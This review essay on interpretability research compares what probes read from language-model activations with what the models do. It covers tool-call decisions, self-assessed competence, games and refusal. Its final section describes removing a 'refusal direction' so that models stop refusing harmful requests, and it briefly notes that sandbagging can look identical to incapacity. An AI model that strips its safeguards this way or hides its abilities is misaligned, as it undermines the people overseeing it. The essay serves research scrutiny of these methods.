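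Some of the missed calls would not have helped. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish the need for a tool from its utility, which is how much it improves the answer. They had GPT-OSS-120B describe 500 people, places and other entities with and without web search. Search improved only 44% of the answers that were poor or middling without it, and it made 32% of the good ones worse. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, also had trouble choosing when to search. It scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when forced to search every time, and 0.85 when it decided for itself. Choosing the better of the answers with and without search for each entity would have given 0.94, an upper bound because it uses hindsight.

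### Reading need and action separately

Cheng and colleagues trained two linear probes on the residual stream to find out whether the models had the information they failed to use. The need probe predicted whether the model needed the tool, and the action probe predicted whether the model would call it. They scored both with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, gives 0 for guessing, and does not reward a probe for always choosing the more common label. The action probe scored at least 0.4 across most layers and token positions in nearly every model. The need probe reached that level in broad regions of the middle and late layers on arithmetic, but in much smaller regions on TruthfulQA.

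The two probes' directions partly aligned at some middle layers, most clearly in the Qwen models on arithmetic, but this alignment had nearly disappeared by the late layers at the last prompt token. In Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine similarity at the last layer was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA. Near-perpendicular directions are weak evidence of separation, and need could already have influenced the action in earlier layers, where they overlap more.

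For each question, Cheng and colleagues then compared whether the model needed the tool, what the need probe indicated at the last token and layer, and whether the model called the tool. In most mismatches between need and action, the probe's output was correct but the model acted against it, which they call a "knowing-doing gap". Many of these outputs were close to 0 or 1, so an uncertain reading does not explain those cases.

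That description assumes the probe's output is the model's own recognition. But the researchers trained the probe on the true labels, so a good probe will match those labels on most questions, and nearly all the mismatches must then fall in the second stage. The same pattern would appear if the activations carried the information but no later component used it. The tracing does establish that a linear classifier can use the model's activations to make better decisions than the model does.

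The researchers then used the need probe to control whether the model called the tool. If the probe predicted that the model needed the tool, they forced the token that opens a call. Otherwise, they blocked that token.

| Held-out questions | Mismatch, model decides | Mismatch, probe decides |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.58% | 9.42% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.49% | 19.92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.83% | 14.75% |
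| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.66% | 15.85% |

The figures in the last column are the probe's error rates, since the model no longer determines whether to call. The drop from 41.58% to 9.42% is also less impressive than it looks, because Qwen3-8B needed the calculator on only 14.4% of the arithmetic problems, so never calling it would have done almost as well. The result for Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic is more impressive, because that model needed the calculator on about 40% of problems and no fixed rule would have done nearly as well as the probe.

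Steering along the action probe's direction changed behaviour much as the tool-call vector does. It corrected 94.5% to 100% of the wrong decisions on arithmetic and 66.2% to 99.1% on TruthfulQA. Cheng and colleagues did not steer along the need direction because, they argue, no output faithfully shows what the model internally recognises. Half of a double dissociation is therefore untested. Steering along the need direction could still show whether the model calls tools more often or whether its unaided accuracy changes. If neither changed, the direction would look like a by-product of reading the question, with no effect on competence or propensity.

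### A clearer signal on a designed benchmark

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger signal in six Qwen and Llama models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers built When2Tool, a set of tasks at three levels of difficulty that test calculation, factual knowledge and tracing long procedures. They counted a tool as necessary if the model failed the task without it. They trained a linear probe on the last prompt token's activations from all layers at once.

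The probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96, meaning it would rank a random task that needs a tool above a random one that doesn't 89% to 96% of the time. The models themselves were much less selective about when they called tools. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

Sun and colleagues used the probe more gently than Cheng's group did, to choose the first sentence of the model's reply. That sentence said either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool, and the model then continued from there. On average, this cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell much more, from 79.5% to 69.7%.

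In Qwen3-4B, they also compared the probe with other ways of choosing the opening sentence, including the model's probability of starting a call. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe and 85.6% with the model's call probability. Asking the model whether it could manage without tools gave 87.1%. So the activations held information about whether a tool was needed that neither the model's inclination to call nor its stated judgement fully reflected.

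Fine-tuning did not easily connect the model's sense of what it can do with what it does. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on examples in which it answered directly when it could and called a tool when it could not. With 900 examples, accuracy rose from 89.2% to 91.3%, but the average number of tool calls per task barely changed, from 0.94 to 0.95. With 6,000 examples, the average rose to 1.00. They caution that other training methods might work better.

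### Competence, or how hard the question looks

A need probe might measure how hard a question looks rather than anything about the model's own abilities. Long sums with large numbers look hard, for example, and a probe could learn the level of apparent difficulty at which this particular model starts to fail. Labelling need separately for each model does not rule this out, because the probe can learn a different cut-off for each one.

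The weaker results on TruthfulQA fit this reading. As Cheng and colleagues note, the wording of a factual question reveals much less about its difficulty than the length and digits of an arithmetic problem do. When2Tool shows a similar pattern. Its hard tasks include trillion-scale arithmetic and questions about invented entities, which differ conspicuously from the easy tasks. When Sun and colleagues trained probes on six sets of ordinary search questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.84.

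The researchers also trained a probe to tell easy tasks from hard ones and used it in place of the need probe. At one setting, the need probe was more accurate (84.8% against 82.2%) and made slightly fewer calls. At the other settings, neither probe was better on both accuracy and calls, and the researchers say the comparison does not rule out surface difficulty as an explanation.

Work on predicting a model's success before it answers offers sharper tests. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used school competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. They trained one probe to predict the human rating from the model's activations just before the answer, and another to predict the model's own success rate. The rank correlation between predicted and true values, where 1 means the same order, was 0.83 to 0.87 for the first probe and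 0.40 to 0.64 for the second. Difficulty for people was therefore easier to predict from the activations than the model's own chance of success. But a probe trained on a model's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did, which counts against the simplest form of the rival reading.

The signal also weakened as the model reasoned for longer. In GPT-OSS-20B, its correlation with the model's own success fell from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.40 at high effort, probably because success then depends more on what happens during the reasoning, which activations recorded beforehand cannot fully reflect. Those activations still carry some information about how the reasoning will turn out. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) used Llama-3.1-8B's activations to predict whether a chain of thought would end in the right answer, before the model had written any of it. Accuracy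 ranged from 60.0% to 76.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. It was highest on the olympiad problems, where a classifier that saw only the text reached 69.1%.

Another alternative explanation, besides human difficulty, is that a question can be hard for language models in general. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested for this by predicting one model's correctness from another model's activations. If a probe on Llama predicts Qwen's errors as well as a probe on Qwen does, the signal comes from the question rather than from anything specific to Qwen. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, a model's own activations predicted its correctness little or no better than another model's did on the full test sets.

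But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe on one model could predict the other's results just by predicting its own model's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own activations predicted its results better than the other model's activations did, for every model and every factual dataset. The advantage was small, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score, and it did not appear in mathematics.

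*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found even less private knowledge at a larger scale. After fine-tuning on the task, Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B would answer correctly.

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) gives somewhat stronger evidence for factual questions. The paper finds a direction in a model's activations by taking the difference between the mean for trivia questions the model goes on to answer correctly and the mean for those it gets wrong. In six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, this direction also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals. It beat the best alternative, such as a classifier using embeddings of the question text, by 4 to 22 AUROC points, but it failed on school mathematics problems. Some of the models sometimes answered "I don't know"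 without being told that they could, mostly on questions where the direction predicted failure. Answering "I don't know" is therefore one behaviour that does correlate with the internal signal, whether or not the signal causes it.

Probes therefore detect need most easily in arithmetic, where there is the least evidence that they detect anything specific to the model. On factual questions, some of the signal does seem specific to the model, but it is weak. The most striking probe results above should be read mainly as evidence that models represent difficulty and do not fully use it when deciding whether to call a tool.

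Even a signal specific to one model may track whether the model judges its answer correct, rather than whether the answer is correct. Because the two usually agree, *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) uses constructed cases in which they conflict. In four models of up to 14 billion parameters, the direction associated with self-judgement transferred between mathematics and factual recall, but the direction associated with correctness did not. A probe meant to measure competence may therefore reproduce the model's overconfidence.

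### When the model states its judgement

Models often overstate their chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) report coding agents that predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on 22% of tasks. On one set of command-line tasks in *Blind Spots* (2026), GLM-5.2's average forecast before starting was 13 percentage points above its true success rate, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B's was 38 points above.

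Actions can nonetheless follow these forecasts closely. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine coding contracts, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. The models estimated their chance of success on each contract and decided whether to accept it. Their choices would have roughly maximised expected utility if the estimates had been right. But the estimates were too high, so the models lost money or earned less than they could have. After seeing its own failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about the ideal 50%, while its stated estimates fell much less. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as often as before.

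The estimate in these trials was part of the text from which the model produced its decision, which may be why the result looks like the reverse of a knowing-doing gap. Cheng and colleagues similarly asked their models to say "yes" or "no" to whether they needed a tool before they answered the question. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B then acted against its statement in only 2.12% of cases. However, its statements correlated only weakly with whether it actually needed the tool (Matthews correlation of 0.20). Asking for the statement also changed whether it called the tool on 49% of problems. Having a model write down its judgement can therefore connect self-assessment to action, but the written judgement is less accurate than the one a probe can extract.

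*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested knowing and acting separately in 18 models on a benchmark of 1,076 tasks. In one run, the model only listed the tools a task required. In another, it carried out the task and could call any tool. The scores below are the average overlap between the tools listed or called and the correct set, which is empty for tasks that need no tools.

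| Model | Tools needed: listed | Tools needed: used | No tools needed: listed | No tools needed: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 98.7% | 57.3% | 8.0% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 97.7% | 97.2% | 24.6% | 18.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 92.6% | 29.2% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 98.4% | 96.2% | 44.7% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 96.6% | 81.5% | 94.2% | 58.5% |
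| GPT-5.5 (reasoning) | 98.0% | 93.9% | 68.1% | 32.7% |

These labels come from a fixed rubric that assumes any model can translate and summarise without tools, so they do not measure each model's competence as Cheng's do. By these labels, even strong models show a large gap between whether they say they need tools and whether they use them. GPT-5.5 correctly said it needed no tools on 68.1% of the tasks that required none, but refrained from using them on only about a third.

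Reasoning improved what the Qwen and Claude models said about tasks that needed no tools, but they also called tools more often on those tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning sharpens awareness without suppressing needless calls. A simpler account is that reasoning made these two models more willing to call tools in general, which helped when a task needed them and hurt when it did not. If so, reasoning raised the models' propensity to call tools but did little to tie it to their view of their own competence.

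Asking a model to reason explicitly about whether it needs a tool can also disrupt its tool calls. When Sun and colleagues told their models to do this before acting, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. It often wrote that it would call a tool and then never produced a valid call. The probe still predicted from the prompt whether the model needed a tool, with an AUROC of 0.93.

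## What probes and angles between directions can prove

The angle between two directions does not by itself show whether a model handles two properties independently. Unrelated directions, entangled properties and even two probes for the same property can all be nearly perpendicular, and properties that a model handles independently don't need nearly perpendicular directions. So although the directions for needing a tool and for calling one are almost perpendicular at the last layer of Llama-3.1-70B, this doesn't prove that the two are separate. Reading it as separation relies on a rule stated in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), that a researcher can change two features independently only if the inner product of their directions is zero.

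### How small a cosine chance produces

Take a direction u of length one in d dimensions, and turn the axes so that u lies along the first. A random direction v of length one has d coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so each squared coordinate averages 1/d. The cosine between u and v is simply v's first coordinate, and its typical size is therefore

|cos(u, v)| ≈ 1/√d

The cosine between two random directions in a d-dimensional space typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, in 4,096 dimensions. Llama-3.1-70B's residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, which gives about 0.011, so the cosines of −0.018 and 0.026 between its need and action directions are not much larger than unrelated directions would produce. Nearly every pair of directions in such a space is close to perpendicular, so we learn little about the model from finding another such pair.

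The formula assumes directions are spread evenly, but real activations are not. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a shared dominant direction that raises cosine similarities even between unrelated representations. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the directions gives a fairer baseline, because those directions come from the same activations but track no property.

### Which angle?

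The cosine also depends on the coordinates. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, considers a hidden state h that the next layer reads through a matrix W. If we replace h with Dh, for any invertible matrix D, and W with WD⁻¹, the output stays the same because WD⁻¹Dh = Wh. The angles change, however. In terms of the original vectors, the new cosine is

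cos_D(u, v) = uᵀGv / (√(uᵀGu) √(vᵀGv)), where G = DᵀD

Suppose u = (1, 0) represents skill, v = (0, 1) represents inclination, and D adds the second coordinate to the first. D leaves u unchanged and turns v into (1, 1), so the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.71. The next layer's weights compensate for D, so it still recovers the two properties separately, and moving the activation along (1, 1) changes only the inclination. Skill and inclination can therefore still be adjusted independently when their directions are 45 degrees apart, contrary to the rule.

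Cain made such changes in two small trained networks, neither of them a transformer. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosines between hidden states shifted by 0.13 on average in one network and 0.05 in the other. Transformers rescale each vector by its length before most blocks process it, so their predictions can stay the same under a rotation of the coordinates, which preserves angles, but not under arbitrary stretching. This makes their coordinates less arbitrary than the argument suggests, but ordinary angles still may not be the ones that affect later layers.

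*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) calls every choice of metric a geometric hypothesis. One such choice is the "causal inner product". *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) explains that this inner product assumes concepts are perpendicular if they do not interfere with each other. A right angle under it follows from assuming that the concepts are separate, so it cannot be evidence that they are.

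### Perpendicular inputs, one output

Even if everyone agreed on the coordinates, a later layer could combine perpendicular signals. Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first, c, is 1 if the activations indicate that the model has the skill for the task, and the second, p, is 1 if they indicate an inclination to act. A unit in the next MLP computes

y = max(0, c + p − 1.5)

and the model opens a tool call whenever y is above zero.

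| Skill signal c | Inclination signal p | c + p − 1.5 | y | Tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |

The cosine between the two directions is 0, and a probe could read each signal perfectly. Yet raising c from 0 to 1 in the third row makes the model open a call, so editing the skill signal changes whether the model makes an attempt. When p starts at 0, adding 1 along p makes the model open a call only if c is 1, so the measured effect depends on which tasks the researcher picked. Adding 2 along p makes the model open a call even in the first row, where it lacks the skill.

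*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar effect in real models, where removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions changes how strongly the model represents the other.

### Information a model carries but does not use

A probe may be able to read a property that the model doesn't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows this in transformers that match brackets, a task where the correct procedure is known. Probes could read the nesting depth, a distance, and which open bracket was due to close next. Removing the directions for depth and distance hardly affected performance, but blocking attention to the bracket due to close made performance collapse.

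A probe can also perform so well in every layer that it doesn't show which layer matters most for behaviour. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe with access to all 4,096 dimensions in Chameleon-7B performed at its ceiling in every layer, although steering worked best at layer 5. The angle between a probe and a feature also doesn't show whether the model relies on that feature. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a true/false probe into simpler features and finds that those closest in angle to the probe are not necessarily those that drive behaviour. Choosing features by both angle and activity changed the model's answers nearly three times as often as choosing by angle alone, but still only 17.6% of the time.

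A linear probe's failure to find a property is also inconclusive, because the property may be present in a nonlinear form, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out. Geometry is still useful. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds that, across several model families, how cleanly two sets of activations separate strongly predicts how well steering between them works. This is a correlation, so there is good reason to test a direction by steering with it before trusting it.

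### The angle between detecting and controlling

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle between a direction that detects a behaviour and one that controls it. The researchers asked Gemma 2-2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe perfectly separated the two kinds of question, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

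Both directions come from the model's output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The detection direction is the average row for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" minus the average row for confident ones such as "Paris". The control direction is the difference between the average rows for openings that comply and openings that refuse. The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. In four models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, the angle ranged from 78 to 83 degrees.

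Galeone and colleagues' own checks show that this angle proves little. A second detector, a difference in means over activations, also separated the questions almost perfectly, and it lay about 83 degrees from the first. Two directions that detect the same thing were as far apart as the detection and control directions. The researchers also studied whether Gemma wraps JSON data in code-formatting marks. Adding one vector removed the marks from every answer, and none of 100 random directions did. But a difference-in-means direction for the same behaviour was nearly perpendicular to that vector. The researchers conclude that the angle does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered.

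They still regard the small positive cosine as a robust signature because it recurs across models. It may partly reflect overlap between the two directions' word lists. Both directions promote "I" and oppose "The", while "It" counts towards detection and against refusal. If the rows for all the listed words were equally long and mutually perpendicular, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.05/√(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11.

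Steering gave more direct evidence. Steering with the difference-in-means detector made Gemma refuse less often, the opposite of what a user would want. Steering with the vocabulary-based detector cut made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%, so that detector had some control over the model's behavior. Llama-3.2-1B, with a cosine of 0.20, declined every question about an invented thing, and Galeone and colleagues call its contrast with Gemma a double dissociation. But a double dissociation requires two interventions on the same model, and they compared two models. Llama also answered the questions about real things, so some information about what is real must affect whether it refuses.

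### Missed hazards in patient messages

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap between a model's internal knowledge and its behaviour, in a medical setting. The researchers gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient messages, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous. A linear probe distinguished hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's answers identified 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%). The researchers put the gap at 53 points, the difference between the two percentages.

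The subtraction mixes two scales. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, whereas 45.1% is the share of hazards caught at one cut-off. That share also came from a keyword search that missed third-person advice, such as to contact "the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised the share to 72.9%.

The probe's score may also overstate the model's medical knowledge. Physician-written vignettes supplied 132 of the 144 hazards, while real patient messages supplied 188 of the 256 harmless cases. A classifier that detected only the source of the text would reach an AUROC of (132/144 + 188/256)/2 ≈ 0.83. The probe scored 0.96 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, so much of its success probably comes from the wording of the cases rather than medical judgement.

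Basu and colleagues' attempts to correct the missed hazards by steering show why random controls matter. Adding a vector that pointed from missed hazards towards caught ones corrected 5 of the 79 misses, but made the model miss 5 of the 65 hazards it had caught. A random direction corrected 7 and lost 7. At ten times the strength, the vector corrected 19 and lost 4, but Basu and colleagues did not test a random direction at that strength. These counts also cover only hazardous messages, so a vector that made the model treat every message as urgent would have scored well.

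### Beliefs and moves in a grid world

Researchers can compare an agent's knowledge of its surroundings with its actions more exactly in a game, where the best move is known. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a text maze by collecting a key, passing a locked door and reaching a goal. They interrupted its reasoning and forced it to choose a move. Adding one sentence that endorsed the model's second choice switched the move in every case where the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed 9.6% of moves.

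Edits to the hidden states at the last 12 tokens of reasoning had much less effect. A steering direction produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, as often as a random direction did. Replacing the entire state at those tokens with the state from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

This contrast is weaker evidence for a gap than it seems. The researchers could decode from those tokens how settled the choice was, but that gives no reason to expect the edits to control which move the model chose. The edits also left the earlier reasoning in place, where the model could still read it. Okcu and colleagues say their results do not show that the model fails to use the information.

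They also put a number on the belief-action gap. From the activations they decoded a probability for each possible state of the maze, and from the model's past moves they inferred a value g for each state. The gap is the expected value that the chosen move gives up:

R = max over moves a of E[g(state after a)] − E[g(state after the chosen move)]

On average, R fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the accuracy of the probe for the agent's position dropped from 34.8% to 13.1%. This is weak evidence that reasoning improved the model's use of the information it encoded without making that information more accurate, because the larger gap before reasoning depends on a poor estimate of the agent's goal. The values inferred for that stage predicted only 29.2% of held-out moves, while guessing among four moves gives 25%.

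### Games against an opponent

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B repeatedly chose between actions A and B against an opponent with fixed habits. A linear probe decoded those habits from the models' activations. Always choosing the best response to the decoded habits would have scored higher than the models' own play in about 95% of games. This main result does not rely on edits. In a separate test, steering along the probe's direction moved play towards the target in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

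The probe may capture only part of a richer representation that governs action. In that case, steering would have a weak effect because the direction was poorly chosen, and the model might still be acting on its beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues reply that the payoff comparison involves no steering, so its result doesn't depend on what the probe's direction represents in the model. They add that a linear probe recovers information in the form that every later component reads first. If the representation behind the action leaves out this information, the model is failing to use available information to play well, and they use "belief-action gap" to mean only this failure.

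The reply shows that useful information was available and went unused, but it does not show a belief separate from the disposition to act. A linear predictor given only the game history predicted the opponent's habits nearly as well as the probe did, so a player who tallied past moves would probably get much of the same gain. Choosing the best response also requires a calculation with the payoffs, and a model that gets this wrong may have a problem with competence at that last step rather than with propensity.

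Part of the loss came from the models' bias toward the letter A. They often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best response, but gave B much less when B was best. The bias stayed with the letter A even after the researchers swapped the labels.

### A threshold in the wrong place

A model's bias toward one answer can hide information that its activations contain. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half of them did. The model always answered "yes", so its accuracy was 50%, but a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

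The researchers then checked the model's output scores, or logits, and computed the margin

m = score("yes") − score("no")

The model answers "yes" whenever the margin m is above zero. The margin averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so it was positive on every question and the model always answered "yes". But the margin alone, with no probe, ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. For example, if valid conclusions had margins around 4 and invalid ones around 2, the model would answer "yes" to all of them, though a cut-off at 3 would sort them correctly. Fitting a single cut-off on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect, mainly by moving the margins towards zero.

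In this account, a gap between knowing and doing needs no separate mechanism for each. One score carries the judgement, and the point at which it tips into action is off. The probe's advantage over the margin was 0.076 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and only 0.008 in the 8-billion one, so little knowledge remained hidden from someone who could read the logits. Villuri and colleagues use the comparison to sort failures into three kinds:

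| Kind of failure | Probe | Margin | What could repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | accurate | accurate | a new cut-off |
| Concealed | accurate | near chance | access to the activations |
| Absent | near chance | near chance | nothing in the activations |

Tool calls have the same structure, since the model opens a call when the call token scores higher than the alternatives. A badly placed cut-off would produce too many or too few calls even if the scores ranked tasks perfectly by need. Propensity would then differ from the model's judgement by a single adjustable number, which is a modest separation. However, a misplaced cut-off cannot fully explain the model's tool use. In Sun and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-4B, the need probe was more accurate than the model's own call probability at the same number of calls, and moving the cut-off would not remove that difference.

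The evidence for the threshold account comes from artificial yes-or-no tasks and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the account has exceptions even there. When arbitrary letters replaced "yes" and "no", the margin in the 4-billion-parameter model sometimes ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, an error that moving the cut-off cannot correct. The 8-billion-parameter model also gave neither answer in 113 of its 1,200 free replies.

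### Why behaviour has to settle what a direction means

Even if a probe beats every baseline, its label still comes from the researcher. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that internal evidence alone is not enough to distinguish mental states with similar roles. Researchers typically list what a belief should do, such as track the truth, cohere with other beliefs and guide action, and look for an internal state that fits. But acceptance also fits most of that list. For example, a lawyer may accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial without believing it. Belief responds to evidence and stays fairly constant across contexts, while acceptance shifts with what is practically at stake. To distinguish them, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe what changes.

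There is a parallel in neuroscience. Weakly electric fish adjust their electric fields when they meet, and researchers studied this response by applying signals across the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such broad signals mostly serve communication and that prey produces narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

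The argument applies to competence and propensity because both are defined by how behaviour varies. A direction that separates "calls a tool" from "answers in text" might track inclination, the difficulty of the task or the wording of the request, and only its effects across many situations can show which. Behaviour can be ambiguous too, because a sandbagging agent and an incapable one can produce identical scores. Friedman and Duede therefore want behaviour to supply the hypotheses that work on internals tests.

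### What a convincing test would need

To show a double dissociation, a researcher has to steer along each candidate direction and measure both attempts and forced success each time. Steering along both directions at once also matters, because the two signals may combine as c and p do above, so that steering along either one appears to have no effect without the other.

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) provides a good pattern for the controls. It steers and ablates along the direction of interest, then repeats the steering with random directions of the same length. If none of 100 random directions has an effect, we can be fairly confident that fewer than about 3% of random directions would. But random directions are a weak control, because many point where the model's activations hardly vary. Directions from shuffled labels, or from a real but irrelevant contrast, are stricter controls.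 Probes also need baselines, including predictions from the text alone and from the model's output margin with a fitted cut-off.

A claim that one property stayed the same also requires enough data. With a success rate near 60% and 200 tasks in each condition, the 95% margin of error on the difference is almost 10 percentage points, so a serious loss of competence could go unnoticed. Narrowing the margin to 2 points takes about 4,600 tasks per condition, or fewer if both conditions use the same tasks. The directions should also keep their effects with tools, wordings and incentives that weren't used to find them. If the propensity direction increases attempts only on the prompts used to find it, it may represent something specific to those prompts rather than propensity.

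## Refusal in conversation: recognising harm, declining, and being unable

When a chat model declines a request, it usually writes something like "I can't help with that", whether the request is dangerous, impossible or too vague to answer. The wording doesn't show whether the model is unwilling or unable. Refusal is the best-studied propensity in language models, and researchers have often measured a model's other skills before and after changing how readily it refuses. The change mostly preserves those skills in ordinary chat models, but less so in reasoning models. Almost nobody has measured skill at the refused tasks themselves.

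### The refusal direction and ordinary benchmarks

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each of 13 open-weight chat models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, by taking the difference between the model's mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Removing the direction stopped most refusals. In Llama-3-8B, the share of replies to harmful requests that contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" fell from 95% to 1%. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't provide them because yoga can be dangerous.

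The evidence on competence comes from six standard benchmarks, which the researchers ran on all 13 models with and without the direction. The table gives the average change in percentage points and the largest fall in any one model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Average change | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | −0.5 | −2.0 (Qwen 7B) |
| ARC | school science | −0.3 | −1.1 (Qwen 1.8B) |
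| WinoGrande | resolving ambiguous references | −0.3 | −1.3 (Yi 34B) |
| TinyHellaSwag | choosing how a passage continues | 0.0 | −2.5 (Llama-3 8B) |
| GSM8K | mathematics word problems | −0.8 | −6.3 (Qwen 7B) |
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | −3.2 | −5.9 (Yi 6B) |

Outside TruthfulQA, most of these changes are too small to distinguish from noise. The main exceptions are Qwen 7B, which scored lower on GSM8K and MMLU, and Yi 34B, which scored lower on MMLU and WinoGrande. Qwen 7B's fall on GSM8K, from 48.1% to 41.8%, accounts for most of that benchmark's average loss.

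TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models. The benchmark includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, on which a model does well by rejecting a false premise. Asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3-8B answered that there is no conclusive evidence that UFOs are alien ships. The edited model suggested reasons for a cover-up. The edit may have left the model's knowledge intact and only made it less likely to contradict the user, in which case TruthfulQA counts a change in propensity as a loss of accuracy.

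Results are similar for newer models. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports MMLU scores for six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Removing the refusal direction changed five of the scores by less than one point and lowered Qwen3-32B's from 74.7% to 72.6%. Removing a random direction left Qwen3-32B's score at 74.8%.

The losses are small partly because Arditi and colleagues rejected any direction whose removal changed the model's output on harmless prompts too much. Their result therefore shows that a direction with few side effects exists, but removing a typical difference between harmful and harmless prompts might do more damage. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* found that in many models, especially the Qwen 2.5 family, most candidate directions were unusable because their side effects were too large.

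Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusals about as well as removing the direction, but it degraded the model's ordinary text more. On replies that Llama-3-8B had written itself, the prediction error (cross-entropy loss) rose from 0.195 to 0.213 after removal and to 0.441 after subtraction. Harmless prompts' activations have only a small component along that direction, so subtraction shifts them to values the model rarely produces. A loss of competence after steering can therefore come from an unsuitable edit rather than from a link between competence and refusal.

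### Larger losses in reasoning models

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, repeated the experiment on four reasoning models. They built the direction by comparing activations during the reasoning in runs that ended in refusal with those in runs that ended in compliance. On test prompts that included borderline requests, removing this direction cut refusals from 93.4% to 3.5% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 60.0% to 7.5% in Qwen3-8B.

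The edited models also scored lower in all but two comparisons on three hard benchmarks, which cover competition mathematics, graduate-level science and reasoning puzzles. They typically lost 5% to 30% of their original score. Yamaguchi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the refusal direction is partly entangled with general capability.

That may be right, but the experiment also differs from the 2024 one in ways that could increase the damage. A chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, and the edit affects every one of them, so a small disturbance has many chances to spoil the answer. The researchers also chose the layer by how much the edit raised compliance while keeping the text coherent, and did not apply the 2024 limit on changes to harmless outputs. Removing a random direction during equally long reasoning would show how much of the loss comes from disturbance alone.

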